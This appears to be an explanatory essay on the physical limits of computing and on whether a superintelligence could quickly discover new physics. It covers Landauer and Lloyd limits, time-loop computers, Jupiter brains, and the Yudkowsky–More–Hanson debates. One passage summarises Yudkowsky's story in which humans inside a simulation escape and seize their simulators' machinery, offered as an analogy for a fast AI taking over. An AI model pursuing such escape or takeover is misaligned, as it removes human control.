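When Naam asked in October 1997 how much computing power the whole universe could hold, Yudkowsky answered "Infinite". Physicists had been working on the same question since the 1960s by asking how much energy, space and time it takes to handle one bit of information. Their results set a finite limit for any machine with a finite amount of matter. That limit is far above the computing power of anything people have built, so a superintelligence could have vast computing power within it. To get an infinite amount, it would need a time machine, an unusual black hole, a new universe, or endless time.

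### Heat, memory and speed

A memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and once someone resets it to 0 it has one. The laws of mechanics never merge two states of an isolated system, so the difference has to survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. That motion is heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that erasing one bit must turn into heat:

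E = kT ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature (300 K), the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of deep space, it is a hundred times lower. A civilisation that captured all the Sun's light and used it to erase bits at 3 K could erase about 1.4 × 10^49 bits a second.

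A computer does not have to erase bits to compute, however. The logical operation AND gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. A result of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs, so a machine loses information unless it keeps the inputs as well as the result. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done without losing information, a method called reversible computing. The machine records each step, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards, which clears the record by undoing each step instead of erasing it. This takes more memory and somewhat more time, but in principle the machine need not release any minimum amount of heat.

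Some erasure is still unavoidable in practice. Correcting an error loses information because it turns several possible wrong states into one right state. A machine that observes its surroundings also takes in information that it cannot return by running backwards, because the outside world has since changed.

The Bekenstein bound limits memory. A region of radius *R* that contains energy *E*, including the energy of its mass, can hold at most

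I = 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

bits. Quantum uncertainty blurs positions and speeds, so a region with limited size and energy has only a finite number of states that anyone could tell apart. For one kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres the bound is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. Sandberg calculated that a single proton could hold no more than 44.

This finite number of states undermines one of Yudkowsky's arguments to Naam. Physical theories describe the world with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Yudkowsky suggested that "a clever Being" might exploit this by using a chaotic process to do calculations of any complexity in a fixed time. Chaotic processes magnify tiny differences, so in principle every further digit would eventually affect the result. Sandberg replied the next day that quantum mechanics seems to rule out numbers of arbitrary precision. The Bekenstein bound supports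 his objection, since a machine could not set or read digits too fine to distinguish one state from another.

Energy also limits a computer's speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that a system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/2E of time to change into a clearly different state. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) applied this limit to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. Its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise this maximum, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly.

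To reach that speed, the computer would have to convert all its mass into usable energy and keep it under control. Its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion, as Lloyd put it. The machine would overheat if more than about one operation in 10^10 went wrong, because it could not remove the errors fast enough. Even at that error rate, it would need an energy flow of 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun. Lloyd estimated that ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform 10^40 operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity limits the accuracy of clocks and so lowers Lloyd's maximum by a factor of about a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing.

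These limits would stop the speed explosion, but only after a very large increase in speed. Starting from Yudkowsky's figure for the human brain, 10^17 operations a second, speed could double about 76 times before reaching Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram of ordinary matter, and about 112 times before reaching the absolute maximum for that mass. In December 2023, a member of the Extropians' successor list asked whether anything limits intellectual progress as light speed limits travel. Resch (2023), in *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?*, answered with Lloyd's limits.

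### Jupiter brains

Some Extropians expected computers the size of planets, which they called Jupiter brains. In his 1999 paper on the physics of such objects, Sandberg designed three of them to see what known physics would allow:

| Design | Construction | Operations a second | Bits erased a second | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | Diamond-like sphere, 9,000 km in radius | 10^49 | 2.6 × 10^32 | 4 × 10^10 |
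| Uranos | Swarm of machines around a star, at the Earth's distance from the Sun | 10^51 | 7.9 × 10^45 | 7 × 10^14 |
| Chronos | Sphere of quark matter, about 100 km in radius | 10^85 | 7 × 10^53 | 3 × 10^20 |

Zeus would weigh 1.8 times as much as the Earth. A diamond sphere much larger than this would collapse under its own weight. Zeus would run at 4 K to reduce the energy needed to erase each bit, but at that temperature its whole surface would radiate only about 10^10 watts of heat. By the figures in the table, it could erase a bit in only one of every 4 × 10^16 operations, so nearly all of its computing would have to be reversible. The processors would form a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, and the connections between them would fill the rest of the sphere.

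The delay ratio is the time a signal takes to cross the machine divided by the time a component takes to complete one step. For a human brain it is about 1, because a nerve signal crosses 10 centimetres in about a millisecond and a neuron's cycle takes about as long. Zeus's components would switch in a trillionth of a second, and a signal between distant parts would take about 40 billion steps. At that ratio, a message would take more than a year to cross a human brain.

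Faster components make this worse, so a machine that has to think quickly as a single mind must be small, and a small machine holds less matter. Sandberg estimated that a mind working as a whole at human speed could extend at most 30,000 kilometres. He thought larger minds might still be possible if they worked in layers, with small, fast modules handling most tasks and slower processes coordinating them. Human brains work in a similar way when low-level circuits react before the person is conscious of it.

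Chronos probably breaks the physical limits that Sandberg intended it to stay within. He gave its core a mass of 5 × 10^35 kilograms, about 250,000 Suns, and relied on rotation to stop it from collapsing. By the formula in his own paper, a non-rotating body of that mass becomes a black hole if its radius is less than about 740,000 kilometres. The surface of a sphere about 100 kilometres in radius would have to move thousands of times faster than light for rotation to prevent this. Zeus and Uranos do not have this problem, and they show how much a civilisation might achieve without new physics.

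### Growth at the speed of light

If each kilogram has a limit, a civilisation can still grow by acquiring more kilograms. Suppose it spreads from Earth in every direction at the speed of light. After a time *t*, it has reached a volume of

V = (4/3)π(ct)³

The volume doubles when *t* grows by a factor of the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. After 1,000 years, the next doubling takes at least 260 years, and after a million years it takes at least 260,000. A civilisation that wanted to double its matter every eighteen months would need 173 doublings in the 260 years after year 1,000, but expansion would supply only one.

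This calculation overestimates how fast the resources within reach would grow, because it treats matter as evenly spread. The Milky Way is a thin disc, so over most of its width the number of stars within reach grows only as about *t*². After 10,000 years, doubling that number would take at least another 4,100 years.

In Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, computing power went to infinity within three years of machines reaching human equivalence. Light takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so nearly all the matter available in three years would be the Sun's own 2 × 10^30 kilograms. If every kilogram ran at Lloyd's maximum, the total would be about 10^81 operations a second. Beyond that, computing power could grow only as fast as the civilisation reached new matter.

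Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applied the same limits to the whole universe. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015), Lloyd found that the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits in its history. Yudkowsky's "Infinite" would therefore have been wrong even for a Power that had controlled the whole universe since the Big Bang.

No civilisation starting from Earth can reach the whole observable universe. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that distant exploding stars were fainter than expected, and concluded that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If the acceleration continues, a ship that leaves today at almost the speed of light can never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 billion light years away, because the space ahead of it will grow too quickly. The observable universe extends about 46 billion light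 years from Earth, so less than a twentieth of its volume is still within reach, and that share shrinks every year. The cosmic endowment, which is everything such a civilisation could ever reach, is therefore huge but finite.

### Computing with a time machine

In *Time Travel and Computing*, Moravec (1991) proposed getting round the limits on speed by adding a component with a negative delay to an ordinary electronic circuit, so that a signal comes out before it goes in. Thorne's work on wormholes had encouraged him to hope that time travel would become possible, "even cheap". *Extropy* published the article in July 1992.

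A diagram in Moravec's 1998 book *Robot* shows how this might work. Moravec took a circuit that turns a rough answer into a better one and connected its output to its own input through negative delays. For example, to find the square root of 2, the circuit could replace a number *x* with (x + 2/x)/2. An ordinary computer that starts from 1.5 gets 1.4167, then 1.41422, and comes closer with each round. In the time loop, the input and output are the same signal, so it must be a number that the circuit leaves unchanged. The only positive number that fits is the square root of 2, so the exact answer would appear at once, without the circuit going through the approximations.

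A loop can also be contradictory. An inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so if its output becomes its own input, neither value is consistent. In another diagram, Moravec listed several possible resolutions: the signal might take a value between 0 and 1, exist as a mixture of both, or fail to appear, or the components might "mysteriously fail".

In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch turned the mixture into a general rule that only the probabilities must stay the same after a trip round the loop. If the inverter's signal is 1 with probability one half, it is still 1 with probability one half after inversion, so there is no contradiction. With this rule, computer scientists could work out exactly what a time machine would add to a computer.

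The simplest proposal is to receive the answer first and do the calculation later. Sandberg mentioned it in 1999, writing that every calculation could then take the same short time. Aaronson and Watrous (2008) gave two objections in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*. The user might receive the answer and then change the question, which brings the contradiction back. Somebody also still has to do the calculation, and getting the result early doesn't make a calculation that takes 10^1000 years feasible. They therefore considered only time loops in which the machine does a modest amount of work on each trip, so that any gain has to come from the requirement of consistency.

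The gain is still enormous. Suppose a lock has eight possible codes, numbered 0 to 7, and the right one is 5. A machine receives a number from the future and tries it. If the number opens the lock, the machine sends it back in time unchanged. Otherwise it adds one and sends back the result, with 7 going to 0. Any number other than 5 would be sent back changed, so the only consistent history is one in which 5 arrives, opens the lock, and is sent back. The machine tries only one code. It would still try only one if the code had a hundred binary digits instead of the three needed here, while an ordinary search could take more than 10^30 attempts.

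Aaronson and Watrous proved that such a computer could solve exactly the problems in the class PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve, given enough time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. One example is whether White can force a win within *n*² moves from a given position on an *n* by *n* Go board. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains many problems no ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time.

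The first half of the proof shows how to solve a PSPACE problem with a time loop. Each trip round the loop performs one step of a long ordinary program, and the machine carries one extra bit for the answer. When the program finishes, the machine writes the result into that bit and returns to the program's first step. This corrects the bit if it was wrong, and the bit stays correct from then on. The only consistent history is therefore an equal mixture of all the program's steps, each with the right answer attached, so the user can read the answer after a single trip.

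The second half shows that the time machine can do no more than this. With *p* bits in the loop, there are only 2^*p* possible strings. An ordinary computer can start with any of them and apply the machine's operation 2^*p* times. By then the sequence of strings must have entered a repeating cycle, where the computer can read off the answer. This takes immense time, but only a little more memory than the *p* bits. Aaronson and Watrous showed that a quantum computer in the loop would be no more powerful than an ordinary one.

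In 1997 Yudkowsky inferred from Tipler's cylinder that physics "explicitly permits computers that operate at infinite speeds". If the time machine worked, the comparison would be a good one, because a computer that used it and an infinitely fast ordinary computer with the same limit on memory would solve exactly the same problems, those in PSPACE. But neither computer would have unlimited power. A time loop that carries *p* bits needs enough matter and space to hold them, so the Bekenstein bound still applies.

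Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (2016), in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, asked what would happen without any limit on the size of the loop. They found that it could solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary program can do this in every case. The time machine would carry a transcript of the program's first steps, and on each trip it would follow three rules:

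- if the transcript shows the program stopping, leave it alone;
- if the transcript is correct but the program has not yet stopped, toss a coin, and either add the next step or go back to the beginning;
- if the transcript contains a mistake, go back to the beginning.

If the program stops, the only consistent history is the one with the complete transcript. If it never stops, the loop contains the starting position with probability 1/2, the first step with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on. Either way, a single look at the transcript shows whether the program stops. Such a machine could, for example, settle Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, by examining a program that checks the even numbers in turn and stops at the first exception.

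Aaronson and colleagues showed that even this machine could answer only the questions that an ordinary computer could answer with the help of a device for the halting problem. It needs unlimited memory, because nobody can say in advance how long the transcript of a program that stops might be. A loop with a fixed memory can't hold every transcript, so it can solve only the problems in PSPACE.

These results also depend on Deutsch's rule, which no experiment has tested on a real time machine. Lloyd and others proposed a different rule in 2011, under which a loop of limited size would probably be less powerful. The hardware might break instead of computing the answer, because the consistency requirement applies to the whole physical machine, including its circuit boards, and a melted computer that drifts round the loop without computing anything would satisfy it. Deutsch thought this was the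 natural outcome. Moravec had similarly noted that his circuit produces its perfect answer only if it "doesn't break". Closed timelike curves may also be impossible, as the previous section discusses.

### Watching an endless calculation

General relativity suggests another way to complete an infinite calculation, without travel into the past. Clocks run at different rates in different places, and in some spacetimes the difference becomes infinite. A computer can then run forever by its own clock, while an observer needs only a finite time by hers to reach a point where she can see everything it will ever do. Physicists call spacetimes that allow this Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, after David Malament and Mark Hogarth.

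The best-known example uses a rotating black hole. *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009) describes a scheme by Gábor Etesi and István Németi in which a computer stays outside the black hole while an observer falls in. The computer checks Goldbach's conjecture number by number and signals her only if it finds an exception. As she approaches the inner horizon, a surface inside the hole, she sees the whole future of the outside universe in a finite time. If she crosses that surface without receiving a signal, the conjecture is true. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) gives a more ambitious example, in which the computer checks whether the standard axioms of set theory contradict one another.

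Etesi and Németi themselves discussed the obstacles in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*. If the computer sends signals at a steady rate forever, infinitely many of them reach the observer in a finite time, and their energy grows without limit. A computer that sends only one signal avoids part of this problem, but it might send that signal arbitrarily late, and the signal might arrive with arbitrarily high energy. Starlight and other radiation that fall into the black hole gain energy in the same way. Many physicists expect this to destroy the inner horizon of a real black hole and leave a singularity in its place.

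Etesi and Németi also noted that in such a spacetime no set of starting conditions determines everything that happens at the point where the observer gets her answer, so she could not be certain that a signal had come from her computer. The scheme also doesn't supply the infinite resources the computer needs. The computer must run for ever, with energy to correct its errors and more memory as the numbers get longer. The black hole must last as long, although Hawking's theory predicts that black holes evaporate. Even if all this worked, the observer could not tell anyone outside the black hole what she had learned.

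Anti-de Sitter space, which has a negative cosmological constant, is also a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, but the constant in our universe appears to be positive. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) argues that quantum effects limit how much time an observer can gain in either kind of spacetime. If so, even an ideal observer can get only a finite speed-up.

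### Making another universe

Several of the scenarios that Yudkowsky listed in the late 1990s involved leaving the universe or owning other universes. The idea that someone could make a universe came from the theory of inflation, according to which the early universe expanded enormously while in a false vacuum, a state with a very high, constant energy density. In the 1980s physicists asked whether a small bubble of false vacuum made in a laboratory would expand in the same way. Only about ten kilograms of matter might be enough, if someone could compress it to the necessary density.

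From outside, a successful bubble would look like a tiny black hole and would not expand into the laboratory. Inside, it would create its own space and grow into a separate universe, briefly joined to ours by a narrow throat. In 1987 Edward Farhi and Alan Guth found that, under the usual energy conditions, a bubble large enough to keep growing must have started from a singularity, and nobody knows how to make one of the required kind. A smaller bubble can form without a singularity, but it soon collapses.

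In 1990 Farhi, Guth and Jemal Guven suggested that quantum tunnelling might get round this. Tunnelling lets a particle pass through a barrier it lacks the energy to get over, and a small bubble might similarly jump to a size at which it keeps growing. Willy Fischler, Daniel Morgan and Joseph Polchinski reached a similar result by another method. Such a jump appears extremely unlikely under most assumptions, and the calculation relies on an incomplete theory of quantum gravity. It remains a possible loophole, since a superintelligence might find a better method.

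Creating a new universe would not give its makers any more computing power. The new universe might contain as much matter as ours, because the negative energy of its gravity balances the energy of its matter, but its total mass as measured from outside would still be about ten kilograms. The throat connecting it to our universe lies behind a horizon and closes too quickly for anything to come back through. The makers could not collect energy from the other side, read the results of a computation there, or even check that the universe existed. They would need negative energy to keep the throat open, as with any other traversable wormhole. One of Yudkowsky's four kinds of Singularitarian expected a "wormhole network of Universes", which would therefore require a second breakthrough besides the creation of the universes.

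Sandberg discussed the possibility that life could leave a dying region for another through a wormhole or a "baby universe". Tipler objected that only a finite amount of information could make the crossing, so a civilisation could not carry an endlessly growing memory from one universe to the next.

### Endless time

A computer with a finite speed can still perform infinitely many operations if it never stops. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether life could do this on a finite supply of energy. He considered a universe that expands and cools for ever. Living things would adapt by running at lower and lower temperatures, thinking more slowly as they cooled, and hibernating for a growing share of the time to shed their waste heat.

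In Dyson's model, the rate of thought while awake is proportional to the temperature *T*, and the power needed is proportional to *T*². The share of time spent awake also has to fall in proportion to *T*. Over a long period, then, the total amount of thought is proportional to the sum of *T*² over time, and the total energy to the sum of *T*³. Suppose *T* falls as t^−0.4. Then

total thought ∝ ∫ t^−0.8 dt, which grows as t^0.2 without limit

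total energy ∝ ∫ t^−1.2 dt, which approaches a finite value

Life could therefore have infinitely many thoughts with a finite amount of energy. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives out in eight hours.

The case for unlimited memory was weaker. A civilisation that stays in a finite region has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself. Sandberg pointed out that it has to keep adding memory even to count the passing years. Spreading out would provide more memory, but messages between distant parts lose energy as space expands, and the parts would have to communicate less and less often.

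Tipler's scheme used the opposite kind of universe. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) he assumed that the universe would stop expanding and collapse to a final singularity, which he called the Omega Point. The temperature would rise without limit, and so would the cost of each bit. But if the universe collapsed faster in some directions than in others, the difference would supply energy, and that supply would grow faster than the cost. With *t* now standing for the time left before the end, the available energy grows as 1/*t* and the temperature as 1/t^(1/3). Adding up the energy and dividing by the cost at each moment gives a total amount of information processing that grows as

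1/t^(2/3)

When the time left shrinks by a factor of a thousand, the total rises a hundredfold. The total has no upper limit, so the inhabitants could perform infinitely many operations before the end, and in that sense they would live for ever.

In Tipler's scheme, the universe's inhabitants would have to spread throughout it and steer its collapse so that no region lost contact with the rest. The scheme also relies on general relativity at densities where physicists expect the theory to fail. If quantum gravity stops the collapse or makes it rebound, computing power would no longer be infinite. Astronomers could at least check the scheme, because it required a universe that would eventually collapse.

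The 1998 discovery that the expansion of the universe is accelerating counted heavily against both schemes. If a true cosmological constant causes the acceleration, the universe will never collapse, and Tipler's source of energy will never exist. Dyson's universe would still expand for ever, but it would never cool below about 2 × 10^−30 K, because the horizon beyond which light can never reach an observer gives off faint radiation, much as a black hole does. Erasing a bit would therefore always take some minimum amount of energy, and a finite supply of energy would allow only a finite number of erasures. Reversible computing would make the supply last longer, but the region inside the horizon has a finite number of distinguishable states, so its inhabitants would eventually run out of new thoughts.

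Sandberg recognised the danger within two years. In December 1999 he cited a paper in which Milan Ćirković and Bostrom warned that a large cosmological constant might be the biggest threat to schemes of this kind. Nobody yet knows whether the constant changes over time. Since 2024 some surveys of distant galaxies have found signs that the acceleration may be weakening, though astronomers dispute how strong the evidence is. If the acceleration eventually faded, something like Dyson's plan might become possible again, but Tipler's would also need the expansion to reverse.

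## Could intelligence alone find and use new physics quickly?

Known physics may allow faster-than-light travel and unlimited computing under a few conditions, such as a large supply of negative energy. A superintelligence could exploit one of these soon only if it exists in our universe, the superintelligence can recognise it from the available evidence, and somebody can build the device. Greater intelligence would help with discovery and construction, but people have disagreed since the 1990s about how much.

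### The 1998 discussion of Vinge's Singularity

The fullest early debate took place in 1998. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that conversations on the subject rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did. Good, Dyson and Tipler were among those who did not. Vinge replied to each commenter before the two-week discussion on the Extropians list.

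Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction novelist, wrote that those who pass through the Singularity would still face the tough laws of the universe and "won't fly faster than light". He also expected breakdowns and power failures to interrupt any group that raced ahead of everyone else, an effect he called a "resistive term". Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity*, questioned this, replying that a superintelligence might get round such interruptions or that they might only be temporary.

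Nielsen, a physicist working on quantum computing, did not dispute the remark about light. In his own comment for Hanson's collection, he gave the reasoning that Benford had left out. Faster-than-light signals would also allow messages into the past, and there is no evidence for these, so he judged such signals very probably impossible even for an AI that dominates the Earth.

Vinge was less sure. He told Benford that some apparently immutable barriers "may simply be misconceptions on our part", although he agreed that nothing in his version of the Singularity had to become infinite. He did not expect superhuman minds to calculate with infinite numbers or leak out of the universe, but he said such things no longer seemed "starkly impossible" to him, partly because he had been reading Greg Egan's novels. Vinge never said which barriers he suspected, so his reply allows for new physics without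 giving a reason to expect any.

Most of the discussion concerned speed. Max More accepted that people would build machines of human intelligence, but doubted that far greater intelligence would follow quickly. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. A mind that merely ran faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and have to work with people and companies that moved at their own pace. More expected a "Surge" instead of a Singularity.

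His point about experiments is stronger than his comparison with human scientists, because it doesn't depend on how clever the experimenter is. The comparison is weaker because human scientists cannot copy their own brains or edit them line by line, as a program might with its own code.

Hanson thought improvement would become harder as it went on. For example, schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain practice. He also distinguished a single gain from continuing growth. If faster machines halve the cost of designing a product, output jumps once, and another jump requires another improvement.

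After Vinge softened his claim that the future would be "unknowable", Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, granted that it was hard to set limits on humanity's descendants and made timing the central issue. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson noted that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, whereas computers had become far faster over the past century without much effect on economic growth. Finney answered that there might be a threshold, with machines beginning to matter once they could run simulations larger and more realistic than any a human mind could model.

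Simulation can replace some experiments. An aircraft designer who knows the equations for airflow can test a wing on a computer instead of in a wind tunnel. But a simulation follows the laws its programmers gave it, so on its own it can show what those laws imply but not whether nature follows different ones.

Vinge also treated rapid progress as uncertain. On 15 September he called a very sudden takeoff the most likely outcome, but the second most likely, in his view, was that programmers would never learn to manage very complex software. He named this obstacle "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" and offered it as a scenario, without claiming it was true. In this scenario, the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each doubling of that power improves the software by the same fixed amount.

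### Where self-improvement could stall

Yudkowsky called More's doubt "the best objection raised" and answered it in *Singularity Analysis*. He described a self-improving AI in terms of its power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the raw computing available to the AI, efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from that power, and intelligence includes its skill at programming. Each gain in intelligence raises efficiency, and once the AI is intelligent enough to design better chips or molecular machinery, it also raises its power.

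A simple sum shows how such a loop can either stall or run away. Suppose that one unit of added intelligence lets the AI find improvements worth another *r* units, which in turn yield *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total gain is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

If *r* is 0.5, the AI's total gain is twice the original gain, and if *r* is 0.9, the total is ten times the original. If *r* stays at 1 or above, the gains continue until something else stops them, such as a shortage of hardware. Yudkowsky gave no numbers. He called a stall a "bottleneck" and the start of a self-sustaining rise the "Transcend Point".

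He expected the main bottleneck to come before human-level intelligence, at the stage where a program can tune its existing routines but cannot invent new kinds. EURISKO, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb, had got stuck there. He thought a machine with all the human abilities would be well past that stage because it would also have a computer's speed. As an example, he imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov joined to the chess computer Deep Blue. This combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, blink, and have the results of a million moves.

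Yudkowsky also made a stronger case for More's position than More had. He noted that all humans have roughly similar intelligence, which might mark a universal bottleneck where machines would stop too. He answered that genes, rather than people themselves, direct how human brains are wired, so the human level is little evidence of where a mind that can redesign itself would stop.

The amount of hardware could matter as much as the design. If the first AI needed a hundred times the computing power of a brain, learning to work as efficiently as a brain would free 99 per cent of its hardware for further growth. But an AI that began with only a tenth of a brain's power might stay at the human level for years. Yudkowsky guessed that such a pause could last ten years at most, and he twice said that More "could be right".

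This account covers how well a program thinks but leaves out the evidence it has to think about. An AI could pass every bottleneck on Yudkowsky's list and still know no more about the inside of a black hole than human instruments had recorded.

He relied on Drexler for his view of how quickly things could be built. In the list discussion, he wrote that he had only an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and that Drexler had "assured" him of the existence of fast infrastructures. His forecast that the Singularity would follow transhuman AI within an hour to a year therefore depended on Drexler's molecular factories. Such factories might build an ordinary machine very quickly, but they would work with ordinary atoms, which are not enough to make a wormhole.

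### General relativity from a falling apple

Ten years later, Yudkowsky addressed the question of evidence in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where people as intelligent as Einstein are common, stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at the Earth, transmitting one bit a second. After six weeks, they have transmitted a grid of about four million bits. The next grid arrives ten years later. Between grids, physicists and cryptographers work out that they are looking at pictures of objects in five-dimensional space and begin to infer how those objects move.

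The senders turn out to be slow and rather stupid beings who are running humanity's universe as a simulation. Three days after the first message, by their clocks, humans gain control of machinery in the outer world. By then, humanity has had half a billion years to plan. Yudkowsky wanted readers to see themselves as the slow aliens, facing a machine that thinks far faster than they do.

Outside the story, he wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity and seriously consider it "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though it might still prefer Newton's theory. This "Bayesian" superintelligence would start with every possible theory, give simpler ones more weight, and adjust the weights as evidence came in.

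Yudkowsky acknowledged one limit on this process, that one bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Twenty perfectly informative bits could therefore single out one theory among a million equally likely ones, and a video frame holds millions of bits. He concluded, correctly, that the theoretical limit lies far above what human scientists achieve. But he also stated the most important exception here, that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

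The rule for comparing two theories, A and B, shows why:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

The left side is the ratio of A's probability to B's after seeing the data. The first factor on the right is the same ratio before seeing the data, and the second compares how well each theory predicted the data. If both predict exactly the same pixels, the second factor is 1, so the data don't change the ratio.

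For an apple falling near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Newton and Einstein differ by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over a fall of one metre. In an image where each pixel covers a millimetre, that difference is a millionth of a pixel, which is too small to see.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal developed this objection in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Many theories fit three video frames of a falling apple. All masses may attract each other, the ground may exert a constant force, or the camera may be aboard an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the AI must assume an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than the apple.

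Einstein reached general relativity partly by noticing that nobody inside a small closed room can distinguish gravity from acceleration. A superintelligence might well have the same idea while watching a webcam video of a falling apple, but it couldn't confirm the idea from the video, because gravity and acceleration would look the same there too.

Two apples would not help much, because their pull on each other is so weak. If each weighs 100 grams and they hang half a metre apart, gravity moves each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, far less than the faintest breeze would. (The essay's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts, and titotal points out that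 nobody does an experiment like that by accident.

Several readers defended Yudkowsky in the comments. One pointed out that Newton's law of gravity follows from Einstein's theory as a good approximation, so observations that fit Newton's law support both theories equally. The commenter argued that Newton's theory would be the natural choice only if it were simpler, and that Einstein's equations fit on one line. Titotal answered that Newton's equations take fewer symbols and are much easier to program. The commenter replied that a law may be simple to state and still hard to compute.

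They did not settle which theory is simpler, but the dispute matters less for technology than for Yudkowsky's modest claim. Mathematicians invented curved geometry before physicists had any use for it, so a superintelligence could surely write down Einstein's equations without data. But it could also write down thousands of rival theories, including some that permit warp drives, and it would have to know which theory is true to build a working drive.

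Titotal revealed at the end of the essay that both of its pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity. Anyone who confidently deduced either theory from those images would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

Yudkowsky's story includes experiments. The humans get onto the aliens' internet, read their physics papers and learn "far more from their experiments than they had". They then persuade an alien to mix chemicals that arrive by post. The plot therefore supports the claim that a superintelligence would learn more from each experiment and so need fewer, but not the claim that thought could replace experiments altogether.

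An early test of the idea came in 2009, when researchers at Cornell University reported that their software had recovered laws of motion from recordings of swinging pendulums. In the discussion thread *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a commenter objected that the researchers had told the program to look for quantities that stay constant, and had chosen a system because it had such quantities. Yudkowsky called the work "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it did not support his claim.

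### The energy gap

The Extropians' hopes depended on physics beyond general relativity, where evidence is much scarcer. Physicists expect quantum gravity to become important near the Planck energy, which combines the constants of quantum theory, relativity and gravity:

E = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 GeV

A GeV is a billion electronvolts, slightly more than the energy in the mass of a proton. CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator, collides protons at about 1.4 × 10^4 GeV. The gap is a factor of about 10^15.

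With magnets of a given strength, the energy a proton can reach is proportional to the size of the ring. The Large Hadron Collider is 27 kilometres round. With the same magnets, a ring that reached the Planck energy would be about 2,500 light years round, and a proton would take 2,500 years to complete one lap. Stronger magnets would allow a smaller ring, but protons radiate away more of their energy on a tighter curve. A superintelligence might invent a different kind of accelerator, but it would have to reach energies fifteen orders of magnitude higher than the present one does.

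The most energetic cosmic rays strike the atmosphere with about fifty times the collision energy of the collider, although a detector covering a square kilometre would record fewer than one a century. If the early universe expanded as the theory of inflation proposes, it may have left faint traces of processes at up to about 10^16 GeV, a thousandth of the Planck energy. The best hope for discovery without enormous machines is in delicate experiments at low energy. Physicists are already using these to look for effects of quantum gravity, and a clever enough mind might find some.

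Another hope is that mathematics alone might allow only one consistent theory of physics. Some string theorists once expected this, but later estimates put the number of possible universes in their theory at around 10^500 or more. A superintelligence might find a principle that picks out ours, but it would still need a measurement to learn whether string theory describes nature.

Knowing the theory might not lead to a technology either. If quantum gravity allowed wormholes only at the Planck energy, a superintelligence with the complete equations would still be unable to make one.

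### The known laws of everyday matter

Carroll (2010), in *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood*, argued that there is no new physics to find in ordinary matter, because physicists already have the basic laws behind everyday phenomena. He wrote that he had no idea how close they were to a theory of everything.

*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on a computer-science blog, objected that leading thinkers in many periods could have claimed to understand everyday physics. The ancient Greeks probably believed they understood it, as did the physicists who followed Newton.

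In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll (2021) argued that modern particle physics differs from Newton's law of gravity because it uses effective field theories, which specify the range of energies where they should hold. Newton's law gives no sign of where it will fail. It might have broken down for strong gravity, for very weak gravity, at high speeds, or for antimatter, and physicists could find out only by testing.

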